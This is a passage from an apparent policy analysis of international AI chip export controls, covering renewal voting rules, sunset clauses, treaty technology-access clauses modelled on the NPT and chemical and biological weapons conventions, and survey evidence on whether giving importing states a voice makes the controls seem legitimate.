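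The Council had also created a "snapback" procedure to restore its earlier sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that complained could veto that vote. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018.

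Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Three weeks later, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count on 26 September, and the sanctions returned that weekend. Iran, Russia and China maintain that their return was not legally valid.

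The UN arms embargo on Iran needed nine Security Council votes to be extended in 2020 and got two, while continued sanctions relief needed nine in 2025 and got four. Both times, the side that needed nine votes lost, and no veto decided the result.

The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The three European governments offered to extend it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The deadline gave them something to bargain with, but it also gave them a reason to act before they lost the power. A supplier whose right to restrict chips expired in June might similarly use it in May rather than lose the ability to threaten restrictions.

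### How quickly a chip cap ages

The Iran deal's limits on enrichment could last 15 years because the physics of enriching uranium does not change. Limits on AI chips become outdated much sooner. The Diffusion Rule capped most countries in its middle tier at about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. Adding up the quarterly sales estimates of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, gives a world total of about 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024. The cap was therefore

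50,000 ÷ 6,900,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

of the world stock when the rule came out.

By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A more recent figure, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If the stock keeps growing at that rate, it will reach

20 million × 2.6² ≈ 135 million

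by the end of 2027.

| End of year | World stock, in H100-equivalents | A cap of 50,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 20 million | 0.25% |
| 2026 (projected) | 52 million | 0.1% |
| 2027 (projected) | 135 million | 0.04% |

In three years, the same cap would have shrunk to about a twentieth of its original share. To keep that share, it would have had to rise to nearly a million H100-equivalents. The projection agrees with a separate estimate by Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The starting figure is less certain, because most of the estimates for particular chips could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and some chips sold are not yet running. But an error there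 would not change how fast the share falls.

The cap already looked small beside individual projects. According to Epoch AI, one American data centre, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024, twice what a country could buy over three years. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, which is a country's three-year allowance every two days or slightly more.

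A supplier could complain that the cap had become too loose. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years 50,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as many. Malaysia would have a far smaller share of the world's compute than the rule was meant to give it, and the United States would face a far more capable Malaysian cluster. Both would have good reason to want the cap revised.

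A rising threshold could solve some of this, but its drafters have to guess the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. If governments had assumed that this rate would continue for three years, they would have multiplied the cap by 216 (6³). Growth of 2.5 times a year would have justified multiplying it by only about 16.

Tying the limit to actual sales avoids the guess. The American rule of January 2026 limits exports of Nvidia's H200 to China to half of the chip's cumulative US sales, as Epoch AI notes. But this cap depends on a single product, so it will stop rising once American customers stop buying the H200. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later as buyers moved to newer chips. A better limit would use the total computing power sold across all chips, which would require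 the companies to report their sales.

A cap that tracks the world total also preserves the existing distribution. About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, leaving 18 per cent for all other countries. A country that starts with 0.1 per cent could stay at that share forever. Automatic increases can keep a cap from shrinking relative to the world total between reviews, but governments would still have to renegotiate the shares.

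The US government had similar trouble with supercomputers. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give advance notice before shipping any computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The president could raise the threshold only after telling Congress and waiting 180 days, a delay that Congress later shortened. By January 2002 the threshold had reached 190,000 million, 95 times the original. The review requirement slowed the loosening of the control, whereas a sunset clause would have ended the control unless Congress renewed it.

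### Who holds power at renewal

Suppose a chip regime has 20 members (five suppliers and 15 importers) and a cap that expires after two years. The table shows how many votes the cap needs to stay in force beyond that, counting an abstention as a vote against.

| Rule at renewal | Votes needed to keep the cap | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 |
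| Majority of each group | 3 suppliers and 8 importers | 3 suppliers or 8 importers |
| Consensus | 20 | 1 |
| Reverse veto (the cap continues unless all agree to end it) | 1 | 20 |

Under a simple majority, the five suppliers need the votes of six of the fifteen importers to renew. They would probably approach the ones that wanted least in return, perhaps offering each a larger allowance, and the other nine could not block the renewal. Requiring a majority of each group raises the number of importers needed to eight and makes it harder to win renewal with small concessions.

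A consensus rule gives every importer the power to end the cap, including one that is helping smugglers. It also lets a member demand something unrelated in exchange for its vote. This has happened with the European Union's sanctions on Russia, which member governments have to renew unanimously every six months. In March 2025 Hungary agreed to renew a list of sanctioned people only after the others had removed several names. That December, EU governments used a different legal procedure to freeze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, so that no single government could release them by vetoing the next renewal. If importing states insisted on consensus, suppliers might likewise try to avoid renewals altogether.

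A reverse veto makes the sunset clause almost meaningless, because a single supplier can keep the cap in force past its expiry date. Importing states would want a reverse veto only for renewing their own allocations.

These votes would matter little if the United States kept the same cap under its own law. As with the Export Administration Act, the regulations could remain in force after the measure meant to support them expired. The treaty would have to require suppliers to drop the matching national control when the common one lapsed, perhaps after 90 days to avoid a sudden gap. This would be a large concession, and suppliers might accept it only for quotas and country classifications, not for control lists.

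### Waiting, habit and investment

Suppliers may worry that **buyers will wait** for a control to expire. For most companies this would be expensive. Take a firm that could buy 1,000 H100s today under strict conditions but prefers to wait two years for the conditions to lapse. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, it gives up

1,000 × $2 × 24 × 365 × 2 ≈ $35 million.

The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. AI chips have become roughly 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the same computing power might cost $18.5 million after two years. The firm would save less than $13 million on hardware by waiting, though it would also avoid two years of electricity and staff costs. It would give up much less by waiting in the last few months, so sales might well dip then.

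This worry is more serious when it concerns governments. Critics of the Iran nuclear deal argued that Iran could obey the limits until they ended and then lawfully build a large enrichment industry. This was never tested, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. A renewable control carries less of this risk than one with a fixed end date, because members can extend it if a country has been preparing to misuse the freedom it would gain when the control ends.

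Suppliers may well also renew controls out of habit, as American presidents have done with their export-control emergency. Members could make this harder by requiring 11 of 20 votes for the first renewal, 14 for the second and 16 for the third. They could also borrow the idea behind 0Y521 and require published reasons, with figures on diversion since the last vote. The treaty would need to stop suppliers from letting a control lapse and adopting a nearly identical one the next day, just as a director with emergency powers should not be able to repeat a 30-day order. Members may still renew a bad control, but they would have to defend it in front of the countries it affects, which BIS does not have to do now.

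Investors are the group most likely to dislike frequent expiry. A data centre and its power supply can take years to build and pay for, and a lender will not want the rules to change every two years. But BIS has already issued a major rule about every eight months since October 2022. A known renewal date would be easier to plan for than an announcement that could come at any time.

Letting a restriction expire also harms few investors, because it gives buyers more freedom. The main losers would be companies whose business relied on an advantage under the old rule, such as the American firms exempt from the licence requirement in Malaysia. Everyone else faces the risk that members will replace an expiring control with a stricter one. The regime could limit that risk by holding the renewal vote six months before the end date and letting chips installed under the old terms run for their working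 lives. Suppliers would want an exception for operators that broke the rules. A lender in Johor would probably accept it, as long as someone other than the supplier decided whether a breach had occurred.

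## Treaty promises of access to technology

Importing states could also ask for a technology-access clause, a treaty provision promising parties access to a technology for peaceful purposes. It would protect buyers all the time, whereas a sunset clause helps them mainly when a control comes up for renewal. Three weapons treaties already contain a technology-access clause, because states that gave up nuclear, biological or chemical weapons wanted an assurance that they could still buy the civilian technology.

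### What the clauses promise

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has two paragraphs. The first says that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This preserves a freedom that states already had and places no obligation on suppliers. In the second, parties promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part in it. Those "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful nuclear energy, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

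Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the second paragraph to biology in almost the same words. It adds that parties must carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest wording. *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars parties from maintaining "among themselves" any restrictions, including those in other international agreements, that impede peaceful chemical trade and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Parties also promise to review their national rules on chemical trade.

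These are mainly rights not to be hindered. If a Dutch company wants to sell a chemical reactor to a Malaysian one, the Dutch government should not hinder the sale without good reason. A duty to supply would require somebody to provide reactors even if no company wanted to sell them, and would have to specify how many, at what price and by when. "Facilitate" means somewhat more than not interfering, but none of the three clauses specifies a quantity, price or deadline.

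Article V of the NPT comes much closer to a duty to supply. It covers nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which some people in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. States without nuclear weapons were to receive any benefits without discrimination, at a price "as low as possible" that excluded research and development costs. They could obtain these benefits through an international body on which they had "adequate representation". The negotiators therefore knew how to write a supply duty that included a rule on price and gave recipients a voice. However, governments never set up the body, and no supplier carried out such an explosion for another country.

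### The dispute over the Australia Group

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with materials from Western companies and used them against Iran. Its members require export licences for the chemicals, biological agents and equipment on their common lists, even when the buyer's country belongs to the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The lists include some chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not list.

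The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long objected to export controls set by groups of suppliers. Its members argue that they have renounced the weapons the treaties ban and, for nuclear and chemical technology, accepted inspectors. They say each treaty has its own rules on trade, so suppliers should not add more, and that suppliers who suspect a country of cheating should raise it with the treaty's own institutions. The barriers also differ between parties with identical obligations, because American rules waive many licence requirements for other members of the Australia Group.

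Suppliers answer that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire the weapons. Many of the goods have both peaceful and military uses, and a government cannot know what its companies are helping to build unless it checks their exports. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* reproduces an American argument that any right to benefits is "conditioned upon the fulfillment of the Treaty's nonproliferation obligations". The OPCW calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful trade a "very delicate balancing-act".

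The wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours suppliers. Article III.2 forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. It does not oblige suppliers to provide these items once safeguards apply, or prevent them from setting further conditions, although importing states can read safeguards as the only condition. Article III.3 requires that safeguards not hamper development, but this requirement does not cover a supplier's other conditions.

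Suppliers sometimes overstate their right to refuse sales under the NPT. Article I's ban on assistance applies only to nuclear-weapon states, so Japan or the Netherlands cannot cite it as a reason to refuse a sale. Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" would mean very little if a supplier could, without giving a reason, refuse a country that had opened all its facilities to inspectors.

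Importing states have a better case over chemicals. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention promises not to assist "anyone" with a banned activity, which justifies requiring a licence and refusing a suspicious buyer. A blanket refusal to sell to a country is much harder to reconcile with the convention's ban on parties keeping restrictions "among themselves", unless there is evidence against that country. If a supplier defends its controls as a way of carrying out the convention, those controls must also comply with its rule against hampering development.

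The biological case is the hardest to settle because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A supplier cannot look up whether a buyer's country is complying with the treaty, and the country cannot easily prove that it is. A chip treaty without inspections would have the same problem.

### What decades of protest have achieved

In August 1992, as governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia Group members tried to reassure critics of their export controls. They promised to review these controls "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied with the convention. The convention came into force in 1997, but the members still require licences for exports to other parties, and their control lists have grown.

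Suppliers can argue that they broke no promise, since they committed only to a review and an aim, and only for states in full compliance. They did not say who would judge compliance. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors were still finding undeclared munitions there in 2026, so suppliers had good reason not to treat membership as proof of compliance. But the undertaking has done nothing for countries whose record nobody questions. An importing state should therefore be wary of a promise to review chip controls if it has no deadline and does not specify who will judge compliance.

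Critics of export controls have had more success in getting text adopted. *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, 2022) shows that the number of words agreed on Article X at eight review conferences rose considerably between 1980 and 2016. The article became more divisive over the same period. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks included designing a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, but they had not agreed on one by the end of 2024. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a framework for Article XI in 2011, which led mostly to training and workshops. Developing countries were still calling for a plan to implement the article in full more than a decade later.

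Some ideas in Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection would suit chip exports. Amanda Moodie, who has served on American delegations, suggests that parties report their export refusals so that others can look for patterns. This commitment could be political rather than legal. Richard Lennane, a former head of the convention's support unit, regards the difficulties as systemic and proposes a standing committee to study them. Malaysia cannot see other governments' refusals under the Wassenaar rules, so even a published count of refusals by country would be an improvement.

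China has taken the argument to the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Fewer than half of the governments recorded as voting or abstaining supported it. The UN then collected governments' views in a report.

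A UN General Assembly (2024) resolution recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and technology. It combines phrases from separate paragraphs of Article IV of the NPT, applies them to all states, not just treaty parties, and drops the limit to nuclear energy. Read literally, this right covers AI chips. The resolution also calls for control arrangements to be "transparent and inclusive", but doesn't name any group of supplier states.

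It is not binding, however, and its main request is weaker than its preamble. It urges governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". Supplier states have undertaken no obligation to sell AI chips, so they can accept that sentence without changing their policies.

A UN committee approved another version at the end of October 2026, Yicai reported, and the full Assembly adopted it in early December. China's foreign ministry called the majority large, linked the vote to AI and condemned the "abuse" of export controls, according to Xinhua. China is hardly a neutral advocate, since it restricts its own rare earth exports, but many of the governments that voted with it have their own complaints.

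### Whether a court can order an export

No tribunal seems to have ordered a supplier to export anything under these three clauses, and probably none could. The NPT has no procedure for settling disputes. Revill and Garzón Maceda suggest raising refused exports through consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, but consultations cannot overturn a refusal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree, but a supplier that expected to lose would have no reason to.

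The closest precedent comes from a different treaty, the 1955 friendship treaty between the United States and Iran, which gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. In October 2018 the court provisionally ordered the United States to remove obstacles that its renewed sanctions had created for certain exports to Iran, including medicines, food and parts for aircraft safety. The US government announced the same day that it would end the treaty. WTO rulings also led China to drop its export quotas on rare earths in 2015. In both cases the judges told a government to stop blocking sales but did not require any company to sell.

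### A clause for AI chips

No treaty in force promises access to AI chips. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies the logic of Article III.2. Indonesia would become eligible to buy chips by meeting the agreement's standards, but nobody would have to sell to it. The lack of a duty to sell matters more for chips than for nuclear goods, because a refused buyer of nuclear equipment may find another seller. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

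A compute treaty could include this clause:

> (1) Each Party shall permit exports of AI chips for peaceful purposes to buyers in any Party in good standing, without discrimination by ownership, unless specific evidence shows a substantial risk of diversion or prohibited use. (2) A Party that refuses an export shall give the importing Party its reasons within 30 days. The importing Party may challenge a refusal before the review panel and a general rule before the board. A refusal that the panel rejects lapses after 30 days unless the council upholds it. (3) Supplier Parties shall together reserve 1 per cent of the computing power they sell each year for the Parties in good standing with the least compute per person to buy at market prices.

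The first two paragraphs create a right not to be hindered, with a way to enforce it. The third is a duty to supply. The wording works as follows:

- "Shall permit" obliges a government to issue the licence. It does not oblige Nvidia to accept the order.
- "AI chips" should mean every chip on the suppliers' control lists. Any chip they added to the lists would then automatically fall under the promise as well.
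- "For peaceful purposes" is harder to apply than it is for uranium, because the same chips can run a weather forecast in the morning and help design a weapon at night. The treaty would need a list of prohibited uses, such as training runs above an agreed limit.
- "In good standing" means that the board has not found the country in breach of the treaty. A supplier could not decide this alone.
- "Without discrimination by ownership" would stop a government from treating an American data centre in Malaysia better than a Malaysian one. Suppliers could still refuse companies from outside the treaty.
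- "Specific evidence" puts the burden of proof on the supplier. Suspicion of a whole country would not be enough.
- "1 per cent" grows with the market, so the reserve would not shrink as the Diffusion Rule's cap did. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as projected, buyers will take about 32 million that year, and the reserve would be 320,000. That is more than six times the old national cap for three years.

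Suppose a hospital group in Jakarta orders 500 H100s to analyse medical scans, and the United States refuses the licence, citing a high risk of diversion in Indonesia. The Indonesian government takes the case to the panel. It shows that the board has made no finding against the country and that the chips are for medical work, and points out that the stated reason concerns Indonesia in general, not this buyer. The United States would lose the case unless it gave a more specific reason.

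It might reply that the hospital's freight agent sent servers to Hong Kong last year. That reason is specific, so the panel would have to decide whether the risk was substantial. Indonesia could offer to use another agent and let inspectors count the chips every three months. If the panel was satisfied, the refusal would lapse 30 days later unless the regime's council voted to uphold it.

Malaysia could use the same paragraph before the board to challenge the exemption for American-owned data centres. The United States would have to justify treating two buyers in the same city differently, whereas at the WTO it would probably need to show only a plausible link to its security. Even if the board could only declare the rule a breach, that decision would make it easier for the panel to reject refusals based on the rule.

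None of this would make the company ship the chips, which it might prefer to sell to a larger customer. The hospital could then apply for chips from the reserve, if Indonesia was among the countries with the least compute. Supplier governments would have to fill the reserve by buying chips or passing laws that require companies to set some aside.

### How a supplier would narrow it

American negotiators would probably not reject the clause outright. They could keep most of the language and change who decides.

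| Draft | A supplier's version | Effect on the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| "shall permit" | "shall endeavour to facilitate" | Indonesia has to show that the United States made no effort |
| "in good standing" | "in full compliance, in the view of the exporting Party" | The United States can disqualify Indonesia by itself |
| "specific evidence shows" | "the exporting Party considers that there is" | The panel can check little beyond good faith |
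| "lapses after 30 days" | "the exporting Party shall take the panel's views into account" | The hospital may win and still receive nothing |
| "shall together reserve 1 per cent" | "shall, where supply permits, give consideration to" | There may be no reserve in a year of shortage |

A supplier would also want a general exception for its essential security interests. If it could judge for itself when the exception applied, it would not need any of the other changes.

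Importing states might compromise by accepting a risk standard lower than "substantial", a smaller reserve, or secret evidence that only cleared panel members could read. They should not accept a version that lets the supplier judge both its own evidence and the importing country's standing, because that would give them roughly what the Australia Group offered in 1992.

The two sides could also apply the full clause to older chips and the supplier's version to the newest. The dividing line would have to move up as new generations came out. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to consider H200 sales to China case by case, so it would struggle to argue that the same chip was too dangerous to sell to a hospital in Jakarta.

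## Whether a voice wins acceptance, and why suppliers would grant one

Suppliers would give up some control by signing an access clause or sharing decisions in any other way. In return, other governments might regard the chip controls as legitimate and help to enforce them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. A chip regime might have one kind without the other. People in Jakarta could still see it as an American tool even if it treated every country fairly. It could also gain governments' support through generous allowances while treating a few countries badly.

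### A standard for the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane reject two simple tests of an institution's legitimacy. The first is whether states consent to it. They object that a tyranny could then make a valuable institution illegitimate by refusing to join, and that weak states often have little real choice. Their example is the World Trade Organization, which a small country can't stay out of without serious harm. Malaysia's signature on a chip treaty would similarly prove little if refusing to sign meant losing its only supplier of advanced chips. The second test is global democracy, in which everyone in the world has an equal say. They reject it because no worldwide political community exists that could make it work.

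Buchanan and Keohane instead propose a set of conditions, and the more of them an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The table applies these conditions to the American chip rules. Those rules are national law, not the kind of institution Buchanan and Keohane had in mind, but they bind buyers worldwide.

| Condition | Present American chip rules |
|---|---|
| Democratic states that respect rights give their continuing consent | Brazil never agreed to the licence requirement |
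| The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights | Probably met |
| No feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits | Unclear, since nobody has tried a shared regime |
| Its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures | Doubtful if a president trades controls for unrelated concessions |
| Outsiders can get the information to judge it and can contest its aims | Weak, since comments close two months after the rule takes effect |

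A regime can meet these conditions without giving importing states a vote, but the people its rules affect must be able to dispute whom the institution answers to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. BIS likewise answers to the president and Congress, who do not represent Brazilian buyers.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside it. If they are right, importing states might sensibly join a chip council even if other members often outvoted them, as long as its decisions bound the suppliers too.

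Legitimacy is useful to suppliers because it gives a government a reason to follow a rule it considers mistaken. Suppose the council orders a shipment stopped in Singapore, and Singapore voted against the order. If Singapore accepts the council's right to decide, its customs officers will hold the servers anyway.

### What surveys show about procedure

People may accept an institution because it makes decisions fairly or because it gets good results. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested both explanations on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some respondents first read a short favourable description of the United Nations or the IMF, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

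| What the description mentioned | Type | Rise in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making, such as public meetings | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

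All six effects were statistically significant, so procedure and results both matter. But an equal say, the description closest to what importing states want, had the smallest effect, raising the average rating by about a quarter of a point. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed security, economic and climate organisations separately, an equal say had no significant effect in any of them. For security organisations, the closest of the three to export controls, only openness and good effects on democracy were significant.

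Smaller groups make real effects harder to detect. People also tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, so respondents might have cared more if they had read that a few countries dominated the organisation. Even so, a chip regime might gain at least as much public confidence from debating its control lists openly as from adding seats.

Surveys on AI governance find some support for international rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Proposals were about 3 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they were international rather than national, and 12 points more likely if they put safety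 ahead of innovation.

The preference for international rules was clearer for military AI, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. International rules were therefore least popular in the two countries that would have to give up the most.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to the question of who takes part. In mid-2024 they showed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China pairs of proposals for a global agreement, with 40, 80, 120 or 160 participating countries. Respondents most strongly preferred broad participation, and they preferred a text written under UN leadership to one led by the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil. Gallego and colleagues plotted these effects but did not state their size.

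Evidence also suggests that the public is less troubled by the present system than critics are. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) reports that, in survey experiments with about 42,000 people in 17 countries, most respondents did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic.

Respondents in these experiments were not asked about votes on chip exports, or told that wider participation might slow decisions or help smugglers. Support could fall if they had to weigh those drawbacks.

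### From public opinion to government conduct

Chip controls depend on customs services and trade ministries, and few voters know what these do. A government might enforce an unpopular rule to get licences, or neglect a popular one because enforcement is expensive. Singapore offered to help with American checks, and Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, although neither has a vote on the American rules.

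Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, provide evidence closer to the conduct of governments. In 2021 they asked 978 officials at 35 international organisations how far member states would comply with the rules of an imaginary organisation. Some officials read that a few powerful members dominated its decisions, and others read that every member could take part. Reading that every member could take part raised expected compliance by 0.145 on a scale from −2 to 2, equivalent to about seven officials in a hundred changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply".

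Replacing public criticism of rule-breakers with economic sanctions had a similar effect, 0.170. The difference is well within the margin of error, so these officials seem to have considered participation about as useful as punishment. More intrusive monitoring had no clear effect. The description mentioned only an opportunity to take part, so consultation might achieve much of what a vote would.

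Tokhi and colleagues draw on social psychology to suggest that people who cannot judge a decision directly rely on the fairness of the procedure to decide whether they can trust it. A government that cannot see the secret evidence behind a refused licence is in a similar position. But the experiment measured what officials expected, and only 8.4 per cent of those invited responded. Nobody seems to have shown that a government inspects more warehouses after it gains a vote.

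Governments complain about exclusion. At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (Chagas 2026, *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*). It is harder to tell whether the complaint affects how they enforce chip controls.

### What a supplier would gain and lose

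Once chips are in Johor, the US government needs Malaysian officials to open a warehouse, compare serial numbers with delivery records or find out who is renting the servers. Threats may not get those officials to do this carefully, and if they report no smuggling, Washington cannot easily tell whether there was none or they did not look hard.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose smugglers try to divert 10,000 chips a year through one country. The supplier alone stops 30 per cent of them, but with the full help of local officials it stops 70 per cent. That help keeps another 4,000 chips a year from the smugglers.

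In return for a vote, the supplier may have to accept some sales that it would have refused. Suppose half the chips in those sales are meant for smugglers and local officials again help to stop 70 per cent of them. The number of extra chips, *x*, that would cancel the gain is given by

*x* × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4,000, so *x* ≈ 26,700.

That looks like a good deal for the supplier only if the country would not have helped without a vote. If the two governments can already stop 60 per cent with the country's current cooperation, the vote saves only another 1,000 chips, and about 6,700 doubtful sales would cancel the gain.

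Singapore is probably closer to the second case. Indonesia has no comprehensive export-control law, so money and training might improve its enforcement more than a vote would. A vote should make the most difference where a government is able but reluctant to help. Malaysia, whose largest trading partner is China, may best fit that description.

The supplier would also lose bargaining power. A US president can currently offer chips in return for investment, minerals or help on an unrelated dispute, and can tighten or relax controls before a summit. Shared rules would limit such offers. The rules would also be hard to take back, as the long dispute over IMF quotas suggests.

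### When powerful states give way

A state's bargaining power depends partly on its outside options, meaning what it can do if talks fail. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy argues that international institutions redistribute influence faster when dissatisfied members have good alternatives, because their threats to leave are credible. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more influence at both the World Bank and the IMF and threatened to withhold money. The World Bank agreed much sooner than the IMF. Lipscy argues that this is because many kinds of donor can provide development aid, while there are good reasons for a single institution to manage financial crises. *Explaining Institutional Change*, an article making the same argument, compares these two institutions because they have the same members, so differences in membership cannot explain the result.

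A threat to leave does not always work, even for a powerful state. The United States paid the largest share of UNESCO's budget but was often outvoted, and it left in 1984. Serious reform began only in 1999, according to Lipscy, and the country stayed away for nearly twenty years. If importing states won a majority on a chip board and regularly used it against the main supplier, that supplier could do the same and withdraw its chips.

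Importing states' own outside option is mainly China, and so far it is a weak one. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Epoch AI's estimates imply that companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025. Even if each Huawei chip had matched an H100, Huawei's output would have been

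200,000 ÷ 13,000,000 ≈ 1.5 per cent

of that total. Production has probably grown since, but Chinese buyers want these chips too.

Washington also makes it riskier to use Huawei's chips instead. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement almost immediately.

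Renting computing power from a Chinese cloud company is easier than buying chips. Alibaba and Huawei both have data centres in South-East Asia, and a Thai company can rent from them without importing anything. But the November rule restricts the supply of advanced American chips to Chinese-owned data centres, so these services will increasingly depend on older or Chinese hardware. They may be good enough to run a bank's customer service but not to train a leading model. Customers would also depend on Beijing instead of Washington, and China does not give them a vote either.

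China's experience fits Lipscy's theory. It has the best alternative to American chips, and in January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on selling it the H200. Supporters of such sales had argued that selling to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology. China got better terms without any formal say in the rules, and other buyers might do the same as Chinese chips improve. A vote on American exports would be worth less to importing states once they could credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

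A supplier that expects to lose its lead has a reason to share decisions early. Lipscy notes that institutions tend to preserve the balance of power that existed when they were founded. By one common measure of national power, Japan overtook Britain and France around the 1970s but still has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The United States could now agree to a regime that gave it a large share of the votes and hope to keep that share after China caught up.

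This would work only while members had no good reason to leave. Indonesia, for example, could abandon a regime it considered unfair once Chinese chips were good enough. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons may last longer than support based on self-interest, because interests change. An early offer might therefore need to be fair enough that importing states would want to stay.

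Suppliers could also offer a right to leave instead of more votes. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, weaker states feared in 1944 that weighted voting in the new IMF would expose them to unwelcome changes, and Western powers reassured them with an exit clause. In a chip treaty, such a clause would be worth little unless a departing country could keep its chips running, and O'Keefe warns against allowing that.

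### The case for keeping control

A supplier could argue that security decisions belong to those who bear the risk. If Malaysia votes to release chips that end up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, American or Taiwanese soldiers may suffer for the mistake, while Malaysia would lose far less.

This is a good reason for a supplier to keep a veto over sales to suspected military users, but a weaker reason to exclude Brazil from a debate about its own national cap, since Brazil bears much of the harm from a mistake. The present rules also fail to give power to the states most at risk. Taiwan has more to fear from Chinese military AI than the United States does, but it has no vote on American licensing policy. Buchanan and Keohane object more generally that democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners' interests because foreigners do not elect them.

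Importing states might also **trade their votes for chips**. In the 20-member regime used to compare renewal rules, the suppliers needed six importers' votes for a simple majority. If each of the six wanted an extra 5,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be

6 × 5,000 = 30,000,

less than two days of the shipments that Broadcom made in the third quarter of 2026. The supplier governments would not even have to buy the chips, since they could pay in licences. China could bid for votes too, with loans or its own hardware.

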